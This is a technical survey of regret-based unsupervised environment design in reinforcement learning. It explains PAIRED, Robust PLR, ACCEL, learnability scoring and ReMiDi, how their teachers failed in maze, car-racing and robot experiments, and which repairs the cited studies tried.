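$\Delta(S)$ is the set of probability distributions over states. Fixing the parameters at some $\theta$ gives a level. In a maze, for example, $\theta$ could be the positions of the walls, the goal and the starting point. The parameters can also change from one moment to the next, as with the force of a push on a robot's joints.

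Write $U^{\theta}(\pi)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$. A minimax teacher looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest $U^{\theta}(\pi)$. A regret teacher looks for the level with the highest

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi^*} U^{\theta}(\pi^*) - U^{\theta}(\pi)$$

On an impossible level, even the best policy $\pi^*$ scores nothing, so the regret is zero. But nobody knows the best possible return on a maze that the teacher has just built. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes that regret must be approximated because the optimal policy is generally unknown.

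Dennis and colleagues approximate it with a third agent. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains an antagonist next to the student and counts the antagonist's return as the best achievable one:

$$\text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi^P,\pi^A) = U^{\theta}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$$

Here $\pi^P$ is the student's policy and $\pi^A$ the antagonist's. The antagonist is an ally of the teacher, and both earn more when the gap is wide. Training goes like this:

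1. All three agents (teacher, student and antagonist) start with random policies.
2. The teacher chooses parameters $\theta$, which fix a level.
3. The student plays the level and collects its returns.
4. The antagonist plays the same level and collects its own.
5. The difference between the two gives the regret.
6. The student's policy updates on a reward of minus the regret.
7. The antagonist's policy updates on a reward of plus the regret.
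8. The teacher's policy updates on the same reward as the antagonist's.
9. The loop goes back to step 2 until the policies stop changing.

Step 6 rewards the student for lowering the regret, although giving it its own return seems simpler. The two rewards have the same aim, because the student can't influence the antagonist's return and so can lower the regret only by playing better. The regret reward is noisier, since it also varies with the performance of an agent the student never observes. Dennis and colleagues tried both versions. Agents trained on their own returns learned to solve longer mazes, but the paper's tests on unfamiliar mazes used agents trained on regret.

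### Best attempt against average attempt

Returns vary from one attempt to the next, so both agents play each level several times. PAIRED then subtracts the student's average return from the antagonist's best:

$$\text{Regret} \approx \max_{\tau^A} U^{\theta}(\tau^A) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\!\left[U^{\theta}(\tau^P)\right]$$

Each $\tau$ is one attempt. Dennis and colleagues report that comparing the antagonist's best attempt with the student's average made the teacher's reward less noisy and a better guide to levels that are hard but solvable. But this comparison can show a gap between equally good agents. Suppose each agent gets four attempts and reaches the goal in 30 per cent of attempts, for one point each time. The antagonist's best attempt is a success 76 per cent of the time, while the student's average is 0.30, so the estimated gap is 0.46 on average.

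With four attempts, this surplus is largest when both agents succeed about 37 per cent of the time, and it is zero on levels they always or never solve. So the estimate partly rewards the teacher for levels of medium difficulty, even when the antagonist isn't the stronger player.

### Four levels and two teachers

Suppose a teacher can build four levels, and the two agents currently get the returns below. The minimax teacher's reward is the negative of the student's return, as in the experiments of Dennis and colleagues.

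| Level | Antagonist's return | Student's return | Regret teacher earns | Minimax teacher earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short maze | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Long maze | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The regret teacher builds the short maze. The minimax teacher currently gets the same reward for the long maze and the impossible level. Its reward for the long maze will drop once the student occasionally reaches the end, and the impossible level is the only one where that can't happen.

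If practice lifts the student to 0.8 on the short maze and, as a by-product, to 0.1 on the long one, the regret falls to zero on the short maze and to 0.4 on the long one. The regret teacher now gets the most reward from the long maze. A curriculum arises without anyone planning it, because a level gives the teacher no more reward once the student has caught up with the antagonist on it, and the teacher has to find something harder.

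The short maze also comes first because the maze environment rewards speed. An agent that reaches the goal at step $M$ out of a possible $T$ gets $1 - 0.9\,M/T$. With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist that needs 10 steps gets 0.96 and one that needs 150 steps gets 0.46. If the student fails both mazes, the teacher gets about twice as much reward for the short one. Without the speed bonus, it would get the same reward for both. Dennis and colleagues conclude that rewarding regret can favor the easiest task that the student fails and the antagonist solves, much like the time-based reward in asymmetric self-play. They compare this to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of tasks just beyond what a learner can manage alone.

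The teacher's choice gets harder when the student faces an opponent as well as a level. In an example from *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a teacher separately picks the level with the highest regret and the opponent with the highest regret. Together they produce a regret of 0.4, while another pairing would have produced 0.6. MAESTRO, the method presented there, therefore keeps a separate list of high-regret levels for each opponent.

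### What the equilibrium theorem promises

Dennis and colleagues prove a guarantee with two conditions. First, the three agents are in a Nash equilibrium. Second, the teacher and the antagonist are jointly a best response to the student, so that they couldn't widen the gap even by both changing their policies at once. If both conditions hold, the student plays a minimax regret policy:

$$\pi^P \in \arg\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\pi^A,\,\theta}\; \text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi,\pi^A)$$

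In other words, no other policy has a smaller worst-case shortfall against the best achievable on a level. The proof treats the teacher and the antagonist as a single player whose gains are the student's losses, so the result follows from the minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games.

The second condition is needed, as a small example shows. Suppose the teacher builds only empty rooms, and the student and the antagonist both cross them perfectly but have never learned to get around a wall. If the teacher alone switches to mazes, both of them fail and the teacher gets no reward. If the antagonist alone learns to solve mazes, it gains nothing because it never meets one. No agent can do better by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the student cannot solve a maze. The teacher and the antagonist could open a gap only by changing together.

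Without the joint condition, it is still true that at any Nash equilibrium the student does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weaker result. The student could always copy the antagonist and bring the regret to zero, so the regret in equilibrium can't be above zero. If some other level had positive regret, the teacher would switch to it. This guarantee is weak when the antagonist does badly, as it does in the empty rooms.

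Neither result establishes that training reaches an equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that multi-agent learning doesn't always converge. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) stress that their extension of the theory, in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, doesn't guarantee convergence either.

### Why anyone would want a minimax regret student

Each way of choosing levels corresponds to an old rule for deciding when the probabilities are unknown. Random levels follow Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all cases as equally likely. The minimax teacher follows Abraham Wald's rule of making the worst outcome as good as possible. PAIRED follows Leonard Savage's rule of minimising the largest regret.

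Dennis and colleagues use two small examples to show how Wald's rule and training on random levels can go wrong. In the first, policy A scores 0 on both of two levels, while policy B scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. Under Wald's rule A is better, because its worst score is 0 and B's is −1, even though A never achieves anything. The second example has five levels. A reliable policy scores 75 on all of them, and each of five specialists scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one. The specialists average 80, so training on random levels favors a student that fails completely on one level in five. The largest regret is 25 for the reliable policy and 100 for each specialist, so minimizing the largest regret leads to the reliable policy.

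More generally, a minimax regret policy provably succeeds on every level where success is possible if some policy does, every return is either a success or a failure, and returns within each class differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still relies on this guarantee, with the same condition on rewards.

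The theorem's condition is strict enough to exclude these mazes. A success earns anything from 0.1 to almost 1 and a failure earns 0, so two successes can differ by nearly 0.9, while the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. A student that gives up on a maze with a best possible return of 0.3 has a regret of 0.3 there. A student that solves every maze but wanders, and gets 0.4 where 0.9 was possible, has a regret of 0.5. Minimax regret therefore favors the student that gives up.

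### Mazes

Dennis and colleagues ran their main experiments on a grid with 169 free tiles. The teacher places the student, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks, one at a time. The student sees only a small patch of the grid around it. They compared their method with random placement, a minimax teacher with the same network, and a version with several minimax teachers and several students.

The PAIRED teacher started with short paths and few blocks, then built longer and more complicated mazes as training went on. Its students learned to solve longer mazes than students trained with any of the other methods. Both minimax versions had results similar to random placement.

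The students then attempted mazes designed by people, without further training. Students from every method could handle the easy tests, such as a grid with few blocks, though the minimax students did worse on a grid with 50 blocks. The methods' results differed more on Labyrinth and Maze, two of the hardest tests.

| Teacher | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax | 10% | 0% |
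| Random levels | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from five training runs with ten trials each, so PAIRED's 18 per cent is nine successes out of 50 and the minimax teacher's 10 per cent is five. The direction of the result is clear, but the best method still failed most of the time, and five runs are few for a method in which three networks keep adapting to one another. PAIRED did less well in later tests with other environments.

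In an earlier version of the design, the teacher went through all 169 tiles in order and chose whether to place the student, the goal, a block or nothing on each. Its students solved paths of about 2 steps on average, against about 15 with the final design. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained teacher of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes. Both agents score zero on those mazes, so the regret is zero too. The teacher therefore gets no reward for impossible mazes, but if it starts out building them, it also gets no signal about what to change.

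Dennis and colleagues also tried to strengthen the antagonist. In one variant, a population of agents played each level, and the regret was the best agent's return minus the average. In another, two agents played each level, and whichever did better served as the antagonist. Both variants beat minimax and random training on the difficult tests, but neither matched the original method. They take this as a sign that the teacher needs a fixed partner to coordinate with, as the theorem assumes, but say this needs checking in other domains.

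### A hopping robot

The second set of experiments used a simulated hopping robot. The teacher applied extra torques to the robot's joints at every time step, without seeing what the robot was doing, and the student and the antagonist got the same torques. To give the minimax method a fair chance, the teacher's strength rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 rounds of training.

Once the limit was gone, the minimax teacher could overpower the robot, and the student's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. The PAIRED teacher also lowered the student's reward, but it kept the task feasible because it would have earned nothing for torques that stopped both agents from hopping. In later tests with different masses and friction, the PAIRED students did better and the minimax students did poorly.

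### A reward that comes before the lesson

PAIRED computes the regret before the student updates its policy, so what the student learns from a level can't affect the teacher's reward for that level. Asymmetric self-play follows the same order.

The regret teacher gets a reward of 0.7 for setting the short maze from the example, whether or not the student learns from it. If the student learns the short maze in one round and the long maze in the next, the teacher's rewards are 0.7, then 0.4, then 0. If the student learns nothing from the short maze, the teacher can set it three times and get 2.1 in total. A teacher rewarded for the change in the student's return, like that of Li and colleagues, would get 0.7 for the round in which the student learned the short maze and 0 for a round in which the student practiced it without learning it.

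The reward PAIRED's teacher gets for a level doesn't include rewards from later levels, so the teacher has no incentive to choose levels that will keep the student weak or levels that will make it strong. PAIRED relies on the student being able to learn what the antagonist can already do, which is plausible because both start from scratch and play the same levels. If the student fails to learn a level, the regret stays high and the teacher keeps setting that level.

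## How gap-seeking teachers broke down in training

In a simulated car race, PAIRED's student never closed the gap to the antagonist, and the teacher kept earning reward with some of the easiest tracks it could build.

### A student that couldn't drive in a circle

Jiang and colleagues adapted a standard driving game for the race. The teacher places up to 12 control points, which determine a smooth closed circuit. The driver sees the road from above and controls steering, gas and brake. It earns reward for every new stretch of road and loses a little with each time step. Even a bad driver earns some reward, so training on random tracks already produces a moderately good driver.

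PAIRED did far worse. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, describe how its training went wrong:

1. Early on, the teacher finds tracks where the antagonist does better than the student.
2. These tracks earn the teacher reward, so it builds more of them.
3. The student's return levels off. The antagonist has the same learning algorithm and the same tracks, but it keeps doing well.
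4. After about 2 million steps the tracks become much simpler. The antagonist drives them easily and the student still doesn't, so the gap stays open.
5. The teacher earns its reward without building anything harder, so the tracks stay simple and the student goes on failing them.

After 5 million steps the student still couldn't drive simple round tracks. On 20 replicas of Formula One circuits its average return was 26, and its return was negative on nine.

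The reward can explain why the teacher drifted towards simple tracks when it was supposed to find harder and harder levels. Suppose the student scores 100 on any track, while the antagonist scores 800 on a round track and 500 on one with hairpin bends. The gap is 700 on the round track and 400 on the hairpin track, so the teacher builds round tracks. Once the student has stopped learning, that gap never closes, and nothing pushes the teacher on to harder tracks.

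The equilibrium theorem doesn't apply here, because the student could still gain by driving exactly like the antagonist. Its small, gradual updates never led it to do so. Mediratta and colleagues conclude that the wrong first tasks can leave an agent unable to learn anything.

### A teacher that stops trying new designs

The teacher can also fail on its own. In one maze version, it places up to 60 blocks on a grid of 169 tiles, then the goal and the starting point, and gets a single reward for the whole design at the end. It has to work out from that reward which placements mattered. Meanwhile, both agents keep changing, so the same maze may earn a different reward later.

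Mediratta and colleagues tracked the entropy of the teacher's policy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its choices. The entropy collapsed before training ended. The mazes became sparser, and the students solved only 21 per cent of attempts on 12 test mazes. Such a collapse tends to last, because a teacher that has stopped trying other designs can't discover that some would earn more reward. Sukhbaatar and colleagues saw a milder case with the swimming worm, whose teacher mostly swam in one direction.

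### More parts, more regret

In *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied tasks that a teacher assembles from parts. On a web page, the parts might be a name box, a date picker or a navigation bar. In a grid world, they are subtasks such as fetching a key or unlocking a door. Their argument applies when every task the teacher can build is solvable and a success counts the same however long it takes.

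Suppose a task consists of $N$ steps in a row, and a beginner gets each step right half of the time. It finishes the task with probability $0.5^N$. The best possible return is 1 for every $N$, so

$$\text{Regret} = 1 - 0.5^N$$

This is 0.875 for three steps and 0.999 for ten. The teacher earns the most by adding parts until it runs out of room, and a beginner almost never finishes such a task. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, the speed bonus counteracts this because a longer route lowers the best possible return. If the best return is the same in every environment, maximising regret is the same as minimising the student's return, which is what a minimax teacher does.

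Gur and colleagues derive this degenerate curriculum from a chain like the one above and don't measure it directly. Their web tasks also include a small penalty per time step, so the tasks don't quite meet the condition.

PAIRED would hit a different problem first. If the antagonist is also a beginner, it fails the ten-step task too, so the estimated regret is zero, as on an impossible maze. Gur and colleagues observed this in a grid world with keys and doors, where often neither agent got any reward. Training stalled, and PAIRED's students solved 16 per cent of the tasks.

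A third problem arises when the antagonist stops improving. If it never learns to use date pickers, for example, the student soon catches up with it on everything else, and the estimated regret is zero everywhere. Training then stalls, much as it does in the empty rooms where neither agent learns to get around a wall. In the web experiments, PAIRED stalled mostly on the harder tasks, such as shopping and booking a flight.

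Gur and colleagues changed the teacher's reward in two ways. First, they dropped the fixed roles and, as in a variant that Dennis and colleagues had tried, subtracted the average return of all agents from that of the best one. With two agents, this is half the gap between their returns, so the estimate doesn't depend on one particular agent staying stronger. Second, they added a difficulty term, which is $N/N_{max}$ if the best agent does well on a task with $N$ parts out of a possible $N_{max}$, and $-N/N_{max}$ if even the best agent does badly. Adding parts therefore increases this term only while the best agent can still do the task well.

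| Test task | PAIRED | Both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 20% | 92% |
| Enter an address | 8% | 98% |
| Pay | 16% | 93% |
| Book a flight | 20% | 95% |
| Shop | 6% | 95% |

In the grid world the success rate rose from 16 to 45 per cent. The difficulty term made the larger difference and was enough by itself on easier web tasks like payment, while the new regret estimate helped on more complicated ones. But the difficulty term needs the number of parts in a task to reflect how hard it is. That is true of web forms but not of mazes, which twenty blocks can make trivial or impossible. The method also did worse on real web pages. When the teacher chose from 3,500 parts taken from 200 websites, success on unseen pages ranged from 9 to 63 per cent.

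### Repairs to the trained teacher

Mediratta and colleagues tried simpler repairs to PAIRED itself. They gave the teacher and both agents an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping choices varied. The standard settings had this bonus at zero.

Their other fix treats the antagonist's behaviour as a demonstration for the student to copy, much as in the robot arm experiments of Plappert and colleagues. Every so often, the student's update includes a penalty for action probabilities that differ from the antagonist's. In the two-way version, the antagonist also copies the student.

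The table gives the average return on the Formula One tracks and the average solve rate on the 12 test mazes. In one set of runs the teacher had exactly 25 blocks, and in the other a random number up to 60.

| Teacher | Car racing | Mazes, 25 blocks | Mazes, up to 60 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED, unchanged | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| One-way copying | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| Two-way copying | 220 | 18% | 11% |
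| Entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| Entropy bonus and one-way copying | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| Entropy bonus and two-way copying | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Curated random levels | 531 | 64% | 61% |

The entropy bonus is the only fix that helped in every case, and it is also the easiest to apply. In car racing, it was enough to break the loop. Much of PAIRED's poor performance seems to have come from setting this bonus too low.

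Copying is harder to judge because the best kind differs from column to column, and copying sometimes made things worse when combined with an entropy bonus. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that the antagonist had no need to copy the student in the sparse 25-block mazes because the two agents did about equally well there. Two-way copying also makes the agents behave more alike, which may shrink the gap that the teacher uses as its signal. On the race track, though, two-way copying gave the best result.

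The settings were chosen partly by results on three of the 20 tracks and three of the 12 mazes, which slightly inflates the tuned versions' scores. This seems unlikely to explain the lead in car racing, where the best version beat training on curated random tracks on 19 of the 20 tracks. In the mazes, no repaired teacher had a higher average than curation.

Another experiment replaced the trained teacher with a program that made random edits to existing levels and used the gap between the two agents to choose which levels to keep. This method did worse than the trained teacher with an entropy bonus in the mazes, but it beat PAIRED on a two-legged walker. In both settings it did worse than ACCEL, which uses the same kind of random edits but scores levels using a single student's estimates. So the gap between two learners seems to have been a poor guide to good levels even when no teacher was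 trained to maximize it.

### Throwing away half the training data

The curated random levels in the first two columns come from Robust PLR, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2021. It builds on Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which has no trained teacher. PLR draws random levels, scores each one after the student has played it, and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a store. The student sometimes trains on a level from the store and otherwise on a new random one, which may then enter the store. ACCEL keeps the same kind of store and randomly edits the levels in it.

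The one change in Robust PLR is that the student no longer learns from fresh random levels. It still plays them so that the method can score them, but its policy changes only on levels from the store. This sounds wasteful, and Jiang and colleagues call it counterintuitive.

Their argument treats PLR as a game with two teachers. One picks high-regret levels from the store and sets a share $p$ of the levels. The other picks at random and sets the rest. At an equilibrium the student plays well against this mixture, which isn't the same as playing well against the regret teacher alone. If returns lie between $B^-$ and $B^+$, the student's worst-case regret can exceed the best achievable by up to

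$$2\,(B^+ - B^-)\,(1-p)$$

For returns between 0 and 1 and an even split, the bound on the excess is 1, the largest possible regret, so the guarantee rules nothing out. If nine levels in ten come from the store, the excess is at most 0.2. If the student learns only from the store, there is no excess.

Updates on random mazes could teach the student a habit that fails in long corridors with dead ends. Random mazes are mostly scattered blocks, so a student that earns much of its reward there can do well by walking towards the goal and sidestepping whatever is in the way. Withholding those updates removes the incentive to learn this habit. It also keeps trivial and impossible levels out of training, because neither should score high enough to enter the store.

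In car racing, Robust PLR used half the driving data and half the updates of ordinary PLR when half of its levels came from the store, yet its students did significantly better on the Formula One tracks. In the mazes, its students did better than ordinary PLR's after the same number of updates, though they had played more levels in total. They had learned a strategy close to keeping one hand on the right-hand wall.

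Jiang and colleagues also combined the store with PAIRED's trained teacher. Both agents tried the teacher's new levels without learning from them, and each trained on levels from its own store. This recovered much of the lost car racing performance, but the students still drove worse than students trained on random tracks.

### What the regret estimates track

All of this depends on the score that decides which levels enter the store. With no antagonist, the score has to come from a single student. Such a student usually also learns a value estimate $V(s)$, a prediction of how much reward it will still collect from situation $s$. The two common scores compare this prediction with results:

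- Positive value loss adds up how far things went better than predicted, ignores the moments when they went worse, and averages over the episode.
- Maximum Monte Carlo takes the highest return the student has ever had on the level, $R_{max}$, and subtracts the prediction at each step:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\bigl(R_{max} - V(s_t)\bigr)$$

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these scores pick out useful levels. In its main environment, a simulated robot has to reach a goal without hitting anything, and it senses its surroundings only as distances to nearby obstacles. The researchers collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those a trained student never solved to those it always solved, and compared the scores with the student's success rate.

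Neither score was good at identifying levels that the student solved only some of the time. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate, so it favoured levels the student had already mastered. Positive value loss did a little better, but it was so noisy that mastered levels often ranked as high as half-learned ones. The correlations are modest, and this part of the study covers one student in one environment. Still, the finding fits the training results, where the usual regret-based methods failed to beat random levels with four robots in the same space.

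Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the student's value estimates are the cause, because a robot that sees so little can't tell a hard level from an easy one. Suppose it predicts 0.7 everywhere. A level it has solved once in ten tries and a level it always solves both have $R_{max} = 1$, so both score 0.3. A level it has never solved scores −0.7. The score then separates solved levels from unsolved ones but doesn't show which solved levels still need practice.

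Their alternative doesn't use value estimates. If the student solves a level with probability $p$, the level's learnability is

$$p\,(1-p)$$

The score is the student's success rate on a level multiplied by its failure rate. It is 0.25 for a level the student solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves in 10 or 90 per cent of attempts, and zero for one it always or never solves. The success rate stands for the chance that an attempt gives the student a success to learn from, and the failure rate for how much room it has left to improve. Tzannetos and colleagues, who proposed the score earlier, showed for two simple kinds of learner that choosing the level with the highest score gives the largest expected improvement in the next step.

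The method, Sampling for Learnability, draws 5,000 random levels by default, lets the student play them, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 50 updates, half of the training levels come from this set and half are new random ones, and then the process repeats.

To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random solvable levels, found the ones on which each student did worst, and ran those again so that bad luck in the first run wouldn't affect the score. With a single robot, the methods did about equally well on average over all levels, but the new method was clearly ahead on the worst ones. It also beat the regret-based methods with four robots, on the worst levels of a standard maze world, and on a benchmark with changing rules.

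They also ran a version with almost exact regret, which scored levels by $1-p$ and drew only solvable levels. In the single-robot test, it was the only method to match learnability. Training on high regret therefore worked when the teacher could measure regret. Without the filter for solvable levels, the same score did badly, because $1-p$ is highest on impossible levels and the rule then becomes a minimax teacher.

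The result weakens the case for withholding updates, at least as a general rule. Sampling for Learnability trains on fresh random levels half the time, and it still beat the versions of PLR and ACCEL that don't train on them. Jiang and colleagues' argument assumes that regret is known exactly, but PLR and ACCEL only estimate it.

Learnability works only for tasks with a clear success or failure, and it needs many extra attempts to estimate $p$, which is quick only in a fast simulator. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points to another limitation. A level whose outcome depends on a coin flip always has a success rate of one half, so it keeps the highest possible score while the student learns nothing. Oudeyer's robot had the same trouble with random noise, and the suggested remedy is the same, a signal that tracks whether the success rate is changing.

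### Trained teachers against curated levels since 2025

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) makes the space of possible levels much larger by choosing the level and the instruction together, such as a set of rooms with "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Most random pairs are impossible. For example, the instruction may call for a red door in a level without doors. Students trained on random pairs solved almost nothing. Robust PLR and ACCEL did far better when applied to pairs, and ACCEL learned faster and did better on the worst cases. One of ACCEL's edits takes a failed attempt and sets the new goal to the point the student reached. A version of ACCEL that began with one room, one object and a one-step instruction did about as well as the others through edits alone.

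Here curation by estimated regret easily beats random levels, while in Rutherford's four-robot test it didn't. This may be because, when almost every random draw is impossible, a score helps a lot even if it only separates solvable pairs from unsolvable ones.

The Dreaming in Code method has a language model write levels as programs for Craftax, a survival game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight through dungeons. The model is given a description of an earlier level and the student's current success rates, and it writes a new level, perhaps with fewer supplies or more enemies. This teacher adapts to the student but has no reward, since it is not trained during the process. Its students reached an average return of 48.55. The best comparison was training without a curriculum, at 41.59, so PLR and Sampling for Learnability did not help here. Those two methods could choose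 only among random maps, though, while the language model could also change the rules, the equipment and the goal. When the language model had no information about the student and the earlier level, the return fell to 41.12, slightly below training without a curriculum.

Neither method trains a teacher. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) gives the most direct recent comparison between a trained teacher and curated levels. It changes both the score and the way the teacher builds levels.

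The new score, Maximised Negative Advantage, is meant to identify attempts that went worse than they could have. Suppose the student expects a return of 0.3 at the start of a level and later reaches a point where it expects 0.8. If nothing in the level is random, another player could repeat the same moves and continue from there, so the best possible return is at least 0.8 and the regret at least 0.5. The full formula also includes the return the student actually got. Levels the student has never solved score zero, because an overoptimistic prediction could otherwise give an impossible level a high score.

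The new teacher builds the maze as the student walks through it, adding only the parts that come into view. Each part gets its own reward based on the steps that follow it, so the teacher no longer has to infer which placements earned a single final reward. The teacher never builds parts the student wouldn't see, so they can't add noise.

On small plain mazes, this teacher did about as well as the curation methods and far better than a trained teacher that builds the whole maze in advance, though it started more slowly than curation with the new score. In most random mazes with a key and a locked door, the student can ignore the door, so the few that require the key are hard to find by chance. On these mazes, this teacher beat every other method, and its lead grew when the training mazes went from 13 by 13 tiles to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21. Sampling for Learnability did poorly with keys and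 doors. The new score also improved PLR and ACCEL.

A trained teacher can now beat curated random levels if useful levels are rare enough for random search to miss them. Li and colleagues' teacher also finished ahead of ACCEL when each student was limited to 50 levels, which leaves little room for search. Where random draws often turn up good levels, curation remains hard to beat and takes much less compute. The maze-building teacher makes training take about four times as long, but the comparison counts the student's updates, not hours. In the same number of hours, the curation methods could have trained their students about four times as much.

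## What a regret-chosen curriculum leaves the student knowing and wanting

Most of the failures so far came from teachers that couldn't find high-regret levels or couldn't measure regret properly. A teacher that does both well can still harm its student, because regret measures how far the student falls short on a level but not whether practice could close the gap.

### Levels that no student can master

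In a T-shaped maze, a goal is hidden at the end of either the left or the right arm, and the student gets 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. The two versions look identical, so the student has to behave the same way in both. A policy that knew where the goal was would get 1 on each version, so a student that always goes left has a regret of 0 on one and 2 on the other. A student that flips a coin averages 0, so its regret is 1 on each. No policy has a lower worst-case regret, however much the student practices, so this kind of regret is called irreducible.

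Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, consider such T-mazes alongside ordinary mazes, where the reward is 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. The table gives the regret of three possible students.

| Student | T-maze, goal left | T-maze, goal right | Ordinary maze | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin, fails every maze | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
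| Flips a coin, solves every maze | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always goes left, solves every maze | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The two coin-flippers have the same worst-case regret, so both are minimax regret policies, and the equilibrium theorem of Dennis and colleagues doesn't distinguish between them. The teacher earns 1 on a T-maze and at most 0.9 on an ordinary maze, so at equilibrium it sets only T-mazes, split evenly between the two versions. The weaker student, which can't solve ordinary mazes, therefore never gets one to practise on. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

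If the T-mazes gave rewards of only 0.5 and −0.5, their irreducible regret would be 0.5. The teacher would set ordinary mazes until the student's regret on them fell below 0.5, then go back to T-mazes. In general, the teacher drops any level on which the student's regret is below the irreducible regret of another level. Choosing levels by learnability wouldn't solve the problem, because coin flips also have high learnability scores.

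### Taking the settled levels off the list

The proposed remedy is to play the game between teacher and student several times:

1. The teacher and the student play the regret game until they reach an equilibrium.
2. The levels that the teacher sets at that point come off its list.
3. From now on, the student must keep its behaviour in every history that can arise on those levels. A history is everything the student has observed and done so far in an episode.
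4. The two play again on the remaining levels, and the student may change its behaviour only in other histories.
5. This continues until the teacher has set every level.

In the example, the student settles how to handle the coin flip in the first game and turns to ordinary mazes in the second. Beukman and colleagues prove that the student's overall worst-case regret stays at its minimum throughout, and that its worst-case regret on the remaining levels never rises from one game to the next.

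Requiring the smallest worst-case regret afresh at every point of an episode would be simpler than freezing the student's behaviour, but it can raise the student's regret over the whole episode, as a betting example in the paper shows. The level is either A or B. An opening move that the student doesn't control leads to one room 99 times in 100 if the level is A, and to another room 99 times in 100 if it is B. The student then bets $100 on which level it is in. Betting according to the room earns $98 on average on either level, so the regret is $2. If the student instead minimises its worst-case regret afresh once it is in the room, both levels are still possible, and minimax regret ignores how likely each one is, so the cautious choice is to flip a coin. A student that does this in both rooms has a regret of $100.

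The ReMiDi algorithm approximates these steps with several stores of levels. It fills the first store as Robust PLR does and trains the student on it for a fixed number of rounds. Then it opens a second store and rejects any new level on which the student's observations completely match those from a level in an earlier store. The student's policy changes only on the parts of an episode that no earlier level could have produced.

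Beukman and colleagues tested this with exact regret wherever they could compute it, so that estimation errors wouldn't distort the results. In the maze test, half of all random levels were T-mazes. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on those and did poorly on ordinary test mazes, while ReMiDi moved on to other levels and did better. The result was similar when half of the levels blindfolded the student, though Robust PLR's students still solved many test mazes after training almost entirely blindfolded.

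The clearest case was a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. On some levels the student sees which lever is correct and gets 1 or −1. On others it has to guess and gets 10 or −10. Guessing has a regret of about 19.7, while pulling the wrong lever when the answer is visible has a regret of only 2. Students trained with ReMiDi and Robust PLR did equally well on the guessing levels, solving about one in 64. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's student always pulled the correct lever, but Robust PLR's student failed because it had almost never trained on such levels.

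In the last test, simulated robots either had to walk or had to guess a hidden action for a very large reward or penalty. Robust PLR's ant scored −50 at walking, and ReMiDi's scored 257. The other three bodies showed the same pattern.

All of these tests contain irreducible regret by design, and Beukman and colleagues say that stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a given history could have come from an earlier level, which is easy in a small simulator but may be impractical elsewhere.

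### Learning the wrong odds

In the T-maze, it doesn't matter how often the goal is on the left. In most situations with hidden facts the odds do matter, and a teacher changes them by picking levels. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, study a student that passes through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and finds an apple and a banana in the last one. Only one is the right fruit to eat, and nothing in the level shows which. Eating the apple earns 3 if it is right, eating the banana earns 10 if it is right, and eating the wrong fruit earns nothing. In the world the student is meant for, the apple is right 70 per cent of the time.

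| Share of levels where the apple is right | Average for always eating the apple | Average for always eating the banana |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (the true odds) | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 77% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 85% | 2.55 | 1.5 |

A student trained where eating the apple is the right choice in 85 per cent of levels learns to eat the apple. It has learned correctly from what it saw, but in the real world it will earn a reward of 2.1 instead of 3.0.

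A regret-seeking teacher has a reason to shift the odds like this. A student that always eats the banana has a regret of 3 on apple levels and 0 on banana levels, so the teacher sets apple levels until the student switches to apples. The student's regret on banana levels is then 10, so the teacher returns to setting banana levels. Jiang and colleagues found large swings like these when they ran Robust PLR on the task. Even if the swings stopped, the student with the smallest worst-case regret would eat the banana only 77 per cent of the time and earn about 2.8, because minimax regret does not depend on the true odds.

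The distortion matters only for facts the student can't work out from its observations. If a sign in the last room showed the right fruit, the student would follow the sign no matter how often each fruit came up. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a thesis that includes the same work, describes biased data as a drawback of curriculum learning in general.

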